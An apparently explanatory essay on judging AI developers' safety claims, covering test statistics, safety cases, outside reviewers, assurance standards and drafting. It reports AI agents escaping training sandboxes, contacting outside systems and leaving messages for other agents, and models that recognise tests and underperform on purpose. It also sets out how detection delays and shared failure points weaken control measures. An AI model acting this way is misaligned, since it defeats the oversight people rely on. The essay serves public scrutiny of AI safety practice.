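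A model's single-try score doesn't show how consistent it is. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent and spread evenly over the prompts, a score of 97.8% would have produced 16 right answers out of 16 only about 70% of the time (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right.

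Each measure suits a different claim. For a dangerous ability, one success in many attempts is the right test, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. It was therefore reasonable for OpenAI to count an attack scenario as passed if GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded once in 16 trials. The same rule would be wrong for a filter or an unsupervised loan-approval system, because both have to work every time. A supplier could cite a real result when advertising that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite can handle 99% of simple kinds of task, but a customer who left it to work alone would be badly disappointed.

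Models should fail less often in everyday use than these percentages indicate, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had already made at least one model fail. Individual human testers also made mistakes. They got 90.8% of the original prompts right, and they didn't have to repeat the task 16 times.

### Why it is harder to rule an ability out

One success proves that a model has an ability, but however many times testers fail, a better tester might have succeeded. OpenAI changed its assessment of Astra from "cannot rule out" to "meets" as positive evidence came in. If the model had failed the new tests, readers would have needed to know how hard OpenAI had tried to get it to succeed before accepting that it fell short.

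A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails 16 times out of 16, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%. At that rate, an attacker would succeed after about six attempts on average.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. METR lists an intention not to underestimate a model among the common elements of company frameworks, but readers can't tell from an intention what the testers did. The reasoning setting alone can change a score greatly, so testers who use only a low setting can make a model look much less capable than it is. On the strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with minimal reasoning and 44.7% at its high setting. Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on simple mathematical and symbolic tasks when the researchers turned its reasoning effort from high to low.

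Test results also depend on the tools the model is given. OpenAI's September announcement described what Astra could do against well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". A test without those tools could have given a falsely reassuring result.

Refusals can also hide an ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of attempts at the harmless tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, which cut its strictest score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Refusals are likely to be far more common on questions about weapons. A tester who counts them as failures measures how often the model refuses, but the claim is about what the model could do for someone who got around the refusal.

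Proxy tests add another difficulty. When a task, such as building a real weapon, is too dangerous or expensive to try, developers test easier or safer tasks and assume that a model that fails them would fail the real one. This assumption is usually sensible for people, since someone who can't do basic chemistry won't manage advanced chemistry. It is less safe for AI models, which could fail a beginner's test and still pass an expert's. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models on 19 kinds of task and found that the ones people did well on tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models had trouble counting objects. The researchers wrote the prompts to trip up models, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere.

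One of the better ideas in the frameworks is to test for precursors, the easier abilities that a model would need before it reached a dangerous one. Collman and colleagues credit Anthropic with using precursors because it accepts that no test fully reflects what a model can do. If a model lacks the precursors, the company has some margin for error, but only if models acquire abilities in the order the testers expect.

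The most serious problem is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. If models can deliberately do badly on tests, as Collman and colleagues expect, tests will be least trustworthy after a big jump in capability, when people need them most. Developers now treat this as a practical matter. In its guidelines of September 2026, OpenAI tells teams to track whether models in training notice that they are being tested and adjust, according to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Anthropic warned investors a month later that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline. If a model behaves well only in tests, 3,000 clean trials are no better than 30, because none of them shows how it behaves outside tests.

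A model should find it harder to recognise a realistic test, such as a replay of real work, than an invented scenario, though it may still be able to. Before employees can use a new model outside its research environment, OpenAI replays records of real work from its coding agent and measures how the model behaves, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

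A developer can seldom support a stronger claim than "our testers, using these tools and this many attempts, did not get the model to do it". If that isn't reassuring enough, the developer has to assume that the model can do it and show that its safeguards would hold.

### A small safety case

Test results alone don't establish that a system is safe enough. Someone has to explain why they support that conclusion, and a safety case does this in a structured argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so a safety case is the natural way to support the last claim in the first table. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

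Suppose a developer claims that a model that escapes from its training environment won't do serious damage. The argument below is an illustration, not OpenAI's own, but its evidence comes from safeguards that OpenAI described in November 2026 and an incident two months earlier. 日本時事新聞 reports both in detail. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job.

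| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model will rarely get out | Three layers of isolation, which OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break | The models doing the testing are as good at escaping as the model in training |
| Monitoring will soon notice if it does | It noticed within 15 minutes in September | The next escape will be as easy to spot |
| The company can then stop it quickly | Detection now stops the job automatically, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order | The controls still work during an escape |
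| So an escaped model won't do serious damage | The three claims above | A model can't do serious damage in about 15 minutes |

The conclusion depends on what a model can do before anyone notices, but none of the evidence covers that. Without the last column, this gap would be easy to miss. The Japanese headline gave the 35 seconds, although the 15 minutes before detection are about 25 times as long. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, and a group that size could do a great deal of work in 15 minutes. To repair the argument, the developer would need either to test how much damage agents can do in that time or to speed up detection.

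The first assumption is doubtful too, because the model in training may be more capable than any of the models that tested its isolation.

The value of layered protection again depends on independence. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time and have nothing in common, both should fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a single mistake can disable both, they may fail together nearly 1% of the time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July got past two separations through one internal service, a store for software components. They used it to leave messages for other agents they shouldn't have been able to contact, and to reach the internet. OpenAI's claim that the barriers it added after the September incident are in two independent layers therefore needs its own evidence.

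### Arguments that only confirm

Safety engineers worry that AI developers are copying the form of a safety case without its discipline. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. Their larger objection is that developers tend to start AI safety cases when the model is finished. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because the test planes didn't crash. A safety case started at the end can easily become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company had already decided.

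According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI researcher Greenblatt has objected to safety cases altogether, saying that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The danger is real, since a team that must argue for its own model will naturally look for reasons to go ahead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, which the team gathers throughout development.

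Under OpenAI's guidelines, once a training team has written its safety case, someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes and independently assesses the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. According to the guidelines, any one of them can veto the training run. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, the company should be ready to pause all the affected runs.

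OpenAI's rules on safety cases are new, and the company has described its position in two ways. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company had introduced safety cases. It also said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

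An aspiration became a statement about current practice in less than two months. The statement is the first kind of claim in the table, that a process exists, and isn't evidence that the safeguards work. Evidence for the second kind of claim would include dissenting reports that led to changes and training runs that a leader vetoed. Under the September guidelines, the board's safety committee can see the safety cases and auditors get enough access to check them, while the public gets the findings of investigations into serious incidents. The public may therefore have trouble telling a demanding safety case from one that shows safety only on paper.

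A safety case also needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework requires that risks be "sufficiently minimized" but states no limit, so it is hard to say what result would prove the company's leaders wrong. Collman and colleagues want a number, which would be difficult to produce credibly, as discussed earlier. They also describe an oil industry practice that AI companies could adopt without setting a number. Oil companies separate "known" risks, which they have documented along with a plan or a manager's signed acceptance, from "unknown" risks, which they did not expect. After each accident or near miss, investigators try to turn unknown risks into known ones. If an AI developer published how many of its 2026 incidents came from risks it had already documented, outsiders would have a fair idea of how complete its list of known risks was.

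### Reporting dangerous-capability tests

Readers can't see most of the problems above if a system card gives only a score. *STREAM* (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist for describing tests of chemical and biological capabilities, including how the testers drew them out. Its main argument for a common standard is that a team in a hurry will work faster and make fewer mistakes if it knows in advance what it has to report.

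The standard's supporters first compared it with reports published before it came out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines three such reports from spring 2025, partly to find changes that would noticeably help readers and partly to learn which recommendations developers would find difficult.

A reader without the checklist can start with the details that change the meaning of a result:

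- the version of the model, its reasoning setting and the tools it had;
- the number of attempts at each task, and whether one success or consistent success counted as a pass;
- whether repeated attempts counted as separate trials;
- how the testers treated refusals and answers that broke off early;
- who or what graded the answers, and how often the grader was wrong.

*Humanity's First Exam* gives nearly all of this, although its tasks are harmless. Kelly and colleagues name the reasoning setting for each model and give a range for each score. They also report that 95% of failed attempts were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% ran out of space. They had another model check the failures and found that about 3% of the wrong answers might have been defensible. Readers who disagree with counting refusals as failures can look up the scores without that rule.

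Some details of a weapons-related test could help someone build a weapon, so publishing everything isn't always right. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that the developer leave those details out, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The limits of that statement depend on what the body was allowed to see.

### Aviation, nuclear power and a young science

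Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson, the former OpenAI employee, thinks AI companies should run like nuclear plants. Collman and colleagues write that running a nuclear plant legally takes so much understanding and so many backups that operators can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. They see no such understanding in AI, where the worst outcome could be far worse than a meltdown.

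OpenAI accepts that safety cases for AI should move toward the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power, but doubts that they can reach it soon. It says this is hard because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. That is a fair description of the difficulty, since engineers can calculate much of how a new wing will behave before they build it, while AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. It is a weaker argument for going ahead, because the same difficulty could be a reason to wait.

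Cost is a separate objection. NTIA considered it impractical to require certification of every AI system, because AI will be in so many products. It also noted a concern that licensing would protect established companies by creating what one group called a "regulatory moat" against start-ups. These are serious objections for AI in general but not for the most capable models, whose developers can afford to write a safety case. OpenAI told the agency that it supported licensing for future models of that kind.

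Feakins and colleagues take a middle position. They think the methods of safety engineering suit a new technology as well as an old one, because a team can list hazards, record its decisions and argue from evidence without a mature theory of how the system works. But a young science can't provide the level of confidence that passengers expect from an airliner. The low scores in the study of twelve frameworks described earlier suggest that the companies could have applied these methods much more fully than they had.

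The disagreement is about what a developer should do when it has argued as carefully as it can and the evidence is still thin. Collman and colleagues would have it stop. OpenAI would continue with several layers of protection and pause when something goes wrong, as it did for eleven days after the September incident. More testing alone won't settle this, because the answer also depends on how bad the worst outcome could be and on whether competitors would stop too. But accepting thinner evidence for a release doesn't entitle a company to claim more than that evidence shows. A developer with 300 clean trials might reasonably decide to release a model, but it would still be wrong to tell customers that the safeguard fails once in a million uses.

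OpenAI has since proposed that the whole industry adopt shared limits on capability, and that developers show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each one. It wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or what evidence a developer would need to pass.

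## What an outside reviewer's statement covers

Companies often back a safety claim by naming an outside organisation that has checked it. To know what the name adds, a reader needs the terms of the check, and five questions bring out most of them:

1. Who chose the scope?
2. What could the reviewer see?
3. Who paid, and what other ties does the reviewer have to the company?
4. Who could block, delay or redact the report?
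5. Which date and which version does it cover?

Careful reviewers answer these questions themselves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, write at the top that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that their review is "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but it redacted nothing. The three work at METR and published their review on 20 October 2026, five days after Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR. They explain that they didn't use this access, because Anthropic engaged them before the announcement. Without that explanation, a reader could easily have assumed that they had used it.

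The version reviewed matters because companies revise documents during a review. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It recommended its review of the earlier version, which judged the report as Anthropic first submitted it. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it found several supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. So METR's agreement relied partly on evidence that didn't exist on the day of release. If a company quoted only the verdict, the quotation would be accurate, but readers wouldn't learn which version METR had reviewed, that it found some claims weak, or that it relied on later evidence.

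The timing of a review partly determines what the reviewer can see. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough: some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, many risks depend on the procedures around the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. The attack on Hugging Face happened well before such testers would have received the model.

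Financial ties are the easiest to check. METR relies mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts a significant amount of free model use. But a reviewer also depends on the company for future access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledges that its relationships with the companies shaped the exercise. A company could withdraw silently, METR set itself a high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims.

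### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors have standard wording for how thoroughly they checked. ISAE 3000, the international standard for checking information other than past financial statements, such as a company's emissions figures, has two levels of assurance.

| Level | What the auditor does | Typical wording | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Mostly questions staff and looks for figures that don't fit | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the statement is materially wrong | The auditor found no sign of a serious error |
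| Reasonable | Tests records and controls until the risk of missing a serious error is low | "In our opinion", the statement is correct "in all material respects" | The auditor has positive evidence that the statement is right |

Suppose a developer states that it tested every model before release. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the testing team and read its procedures. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also pick a sample of releases and match each one to dated test records. Reasonable assurance is still not a guarantee, because the auditor could miss a well-made forgery.

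Limited assurance is like a test that found no failures. The value of the auditor's conclusion, "nothing has come to our attention", depends on how much the auditor examined. Readers who don't know the convention will probably take it as confirmation that everything is in order.

METR's reviews don't follow either form of assurance, so readers should be careful about equating them with one. Jurkovic and colleagues had read only what the company wrote about itself when they said "We agree," which sounds like reasonable assurance. An accountant could hardly give even limited assurance from that material alone.

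Both levels also need a statement precise enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks evaluators should spend less effort confirming companies' claims and more producing and publishing evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This objection is strong against audits of statements such as "the risk is low" but weaker against audits of procedure, because an auditor can check whether a dated test record exists.

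*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a finer scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would let readers compare audits, but it measures how thorough the audit was, not how safe the company is. The experiments on food labels suggest that many people would mistake a high level for praise of the product.

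### Certificates and "aligned with"

A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 means an outside certifier found a working management system for AI. The certifier looks for things such as a policy, named people with responsibilities, a process for assessing risks, internal audits and regular management reviews. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for a filter and no limit on a model's capabilities. A company with a weak safeguard could pass if it had assessed the risk, recorded its decision and followed its own process.

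The company also helps decide what the certifier examines. It defines the scope of the system and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls and justifies leaving any out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits each year. An AI developer may release a dozen models in that time, and the certifier doesn't have to test any of them.

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 under the headline "Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI". In the text, it described the certificate more precisely, as covering its AI management system. Someone who read only the headline might think the certifier had judged the AI to be responsible. A buyer can avoid this mistake by asking for the certificate and the statement of applicability and checking that they cover the product on offer.

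"Aligned with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" is weaker still. NIST doesn't certify companies against the framework, and the framework has no pass mark, so a company that uses the phrase is describing itself. OpenAI's statement that its approach "is informed by" the NIST framework, quoted earlier, is a cautious version of the same claim. "Aligned" suggests that someone compared the company's practices with the framework point by point, so a buyer can reasonably ask to see the comparison. If the company hired a firm to do the comparison, the result is that firm's opinion, and the buyer should ask what the firm counted as alignment.

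### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's six staff work in the company's offices on its equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into each category.

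Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is fair with respect to access, but examiners work for a government that can give the bank orders, while METR has access because Anthropic invited it.

On 5 November, METR published its largest study of Anthropic so far, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees, and saw internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

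Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. So the public knows what METR concluded and roughly what evidence is missing, but can't check the reasoning. This doesn't meet Cotra's standard that readers should be able to form their own view from the evidence.

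The study isn't a clean test of the terms Anthropic announced in October, though. METR began its work in August and describes a right to redact "any non-public information", which is wider than a set of predefined categories. A later report on work done entirely under the new terms will be better evidence of how much Anthropic removes.

METR's access changed what the public knew, even with the redactions. In August, Anthropic had publicly said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators,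 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because a doubled pace is one way to cross Anthropic's research threshold. METR thought the July models might already have crossed it, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR had the private report when it reached that view, and no outsider could have raised the point from the public text alone.

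*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes similar work at OpenAI, which found weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. Readers of OpenAI's public statements had no way of knowing about these weaknesses.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has its own scope, and OpenAI can request redactions and publication delays. The table compares two of these arrangements with METR's at Anthropic. The details come from Anthropic, EconoTimes, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms that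 Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Team and length | Six people, with ongoing access promised | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
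| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Limits on using what employees say | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

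The word "request" leaves some doubt about who makes the final decision. Transluce says it has editorial control of its report, but also that redactions could limit the evidence it can share. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete report in any case. Transluce can also ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

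The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a lot out of the reviewer's statement. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and a finding about a similar model would reach the committee but not the public.

Apollo's limit on employee conversations could matter just as much. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that the team rushed a test, there may be no document to prove it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that weakens its own conclusions.

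METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's specialists will analyse models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, but a reader who hears of "four assessors" will probably imagine four groups reporting to the public.

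Critics soon compared the agreements with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

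The assessors agree with much of the criticism. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026), Apollo has said the pilot doesn't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

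OpenAI says the agreements fulfill another promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and is glad that OpenAI made the agreements voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. They do seem to fall short, but OpenAI could still keep the promise, since it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Until the access improves, nobody should cite the pilots as proof that outsiders can see what OpenAI's employees see.

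### When a reviewer's name inflates a claim

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies to name who had tested their models before release. OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said their work added "an additional layer of validation for key risks". Elsewhere, OpenAI has described the work more modestly, saying that outside teams use their own methods to reach a conclusion about "a particular frontier capability". Such a conclusion can be useful even if it validates nothing about the company's safeguards. Readers also can't tell from OpenAI's answer which of the five groups examined what.

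Some critics think the name does harm even when the reviewer is careful. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic, so offering it as a check looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

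Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can publish a disagreement, but it can't delay a release or fine anyone. The charge that METR lacks independence is harder to judge. Gyges wrote in September, and in November METR contradicted Anthropic on an important threshold and told readers how much evidence the company had removed. A reviewer that wanted mainly to please the company would be unlikely to do either. But METR also admitted that it had left unflattering claims out of an earlier report, which shows that it does face pressure to please the companies it reviews.

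Narrow reviews can still be useful despite this objection. The public learns more from three people who read one internal report and explain exactly what they did than from a large team that publishes only a verdict. The exaggeration usually comes later, when the company names the reviewer but leaves out the scope of the review. Readers can detect this by comparing the company's sentence with the reviewer's own statement of scope. If OpenAI writes next year that Apollo Research assessed whether OpenAI's models work against their safeguards, readers should check whether Apollo ever reviewed more than that one part of one model's training.

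## Writing claims and disclaimers that readers can rely on

Several of the disputes above began with a sentence that had two meanings, or with a limit that readers found too late. A company can prevent many of these problems while drafting, although clear wording has drawbacks and lawyers have reasons to advise against it.

### A drafting procedure

Suppose a developer's first draft reads, "We rigorously test our models for hacking skills and will take appropriate action where necessary." A writer can improve it in seven steps:

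1. Put one claim in each sentence. The draft combines a claim about testing with a promise to act on the results.
2. Define the trigger. Replace "where necessary" with an event that an outsider would recognise. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, uses a model that can solve, half the time, hacking tasks that take a median human expert eight hours.
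3. Name the decision-maker. A job title is better than a person's name, because people leave.
4. Put the evidence and its date beside the claim. Pao and colleagues advise companies to document the factual basis for each claim about AI before making it, so a company that follows their advice will already have the material.
5. Put the limit in the same sentence as the claim. Anyone who quotes the claim is then more likely to quote the limit too.
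6. Decide in advance how to settle an ambiguity, since even careful writers miss some double meanings.
7. Publish every change with its date and the reason for it. From January 2027, New York will require frontier developers to do this within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks.

With invented figures, the result might read:

> In October 2026, we tested Model A on 60 hacking tasks that each take a typical expert about eight hours, and it solved 21 of them in simulated networks with no defenders. If a later model solves 30 or more, the chief risk officer will delay its release until an outside tester has reported on our safeguards. If a sentence in this policy has two reasonable meanings, we will follow the stricter one until we publish a change.

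This version is about five times as long as the draft, and someone has to keep it up to date. But a buyer can now ask how the next model did on the same 60 tasks, and an employee who sees a score of 35 knows whom to tell.

"Leadership will decide" doesn't satisfy the third step, because outsiders can't tell whose judgement it was. METR's template divides the work among four roles. A board-level committee oversees the process, the head of research or product is responsible for the risks, a chief risk officer monitors them, and the head of internal audit checks whether the process works. The chief risk officer must not also run research or product development, so that the person who reports a problem isn't the one whose launch it would delay.

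The sixth step is the least common in company frameworks, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides a precedent. Developers of the most capable models can follow its safety chapter to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign the chapter agree to interpret it "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm.

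A rule that the stricter reading of an unclear clause applies would have settled the argument over OpenAI's clause on misalignment safeguards. A rule based on purpose might not have, because OpenAI could have cited the narrow purpose of that row of its table, and its critics the general purpose of reducing risk. Courts often do something similar to the first rule with contracts, reading an unclear term against the party that wrote it. Under the stricter rule, a drafting mistake in a table could delay a harmless model, but the company can avoid that by correcting the clause before the release.

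### Three passages rewritten

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it described the safeguards as its "most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date". This is an empty assurance, because it would be true of any improvement on the company's earlier safeguards, however weak those were. OpenAI's own test results allow a better version:

> In tests before the release on 5 February 2026, our monitor caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts in a set chosen to be difficult, not counting any that the model would have refused. A British government team found a way past the monitor in about ten hours.

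The rewrite would need no new tests and would give attackers no new information, since OpenAI had already published both results in the system card. But it would put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage, because a competitor with a worse monitor and no published figures would look safer. OpenAI would also have to replace the numbers whenever it changed the monitor.

The second passage contains a hedge that removes a duty. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic writes that it "may provide public notice" if it confirms a breach of the policy that involves a material safety risk. With a firm verb, a deadline and a narrow exception, it could read:

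> If we confirm that a breach of this policy involved a material safety risk, the board will publish a notice within 30 days. The notice will state which commitment we broke, when we broke it, and what we have changed. It will leave out only details that would help an attacker or identify the person who reported the breach.

This would expose Anthropic to more legal risk, because regulators and people suing the company could use each notice as an admission. Managers might also hesitate to call a risk "material" if doing so led to publicity, so the new duty could make them less honest in internal findings. Anthropic could reduce that temptation by also publishing a yearly count of all confirmed breaches, material or not.

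In the third passage, a disclaimer contradicts the main promise. In its policy of March 2025, since replaced, Anthropic promised to evaluate every threat model that posed a substantial risk, but left out highly persuasive AI. A consistent version, with an invented appendix and deadline, could be:

> At each capability threshold, we will test for every danger listed in Appendix A. The list leaves out persuasion because we do not yet understand it well enough. By 30 September 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer will decide whether to add it, and we will publish the decision and the reasons.

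Anthropic's tests would no longer seem to cover everything, and critics could easily attack the company for not testing for a danger it considers serious enough to mention. The deadline is less of a burden than it looks, because Anthropic could decide "not yet" if it had good reasons.

### Two models of specific wording

Writers can use the safety chapter of the EU Code to see what a company's framework must contain, and METR's template to find example wording for many of the requirements. Independent experts led the drafting of the chapter, and METR based its template mainly on the Code.

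| Subject | Required by the EU Code | METR's template |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Risk tiers, the reasons for them, and the safeguards each would need | Example tiers with numbers, such as eight-hour hacking tasks for the first cyber tier and 40-hour tasks for the second |
| Responsibility | A description of how the company allocates it | Four roles, from the board to internal audit |
| Changes | A changelog explaining how and why, with a version number and date | The same, published within 30 days of a material change |
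| Breaches | An assessment at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, covering any breaches and the reasons for them | The same, at least every 12 months |

A company could set very high tiers and still meet the Code's requirement for them, as long as it could measure and justify them. METR offers its numbers as examples and tells developers they can choose others. The Code also has a hedge, since signatories will update their frameworks "as appropriate", although they must do so without undue delay after an assessment shows the need.

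METR's disclaimer is a good model. On the opening page, METR writes that it does not believe the template is "state-of-the-art" or "reduces risks to acceptable levels". METR repeats in *Published company policies* that its templates are only illustrations. A company that copied the text might want readers to think that METR had approved its safety plan, but the disclaimer makes clear that using the template does not imply approval.

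The template's change record is less good. In August 2025, METR set the threshold for its automated AI research tier at a model that could complete, half the time, machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. In November, it raised the threshold to 40 hours. It also required stricter security at that tier, so the change wasn't simply a weakening. But the changelog lists it only as "More clearly defined loss of control risk tiers", from which a reader would hardly guess that the threshold had risen fivefold. METR was more candid in the August changelog, which includes the entry "Reduced public transparency requirements". The date of the November update is also uncertain, because the opening page gives 18 November as the last update and the changelog gives 26 November.

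### The case for flexible wording

The change from eight hours to 40 is also evidence against committing to precise thresholds. METR had no product to sell, yet it replaced a precise threshold after about three months. Nobody knows which tests will matter in two years, so a company that commits to today's tests may spend staff time on measurements that no longer indicate danger.

A precise promise can also be impossible to keep. METR's template requires the fourth level on a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation, for its AI research tier, but METR acknowledges elsewhere in the template that nobody has yet developed the measures for that level. A company that copied both passages would have had to stop at that tier or break its promise.

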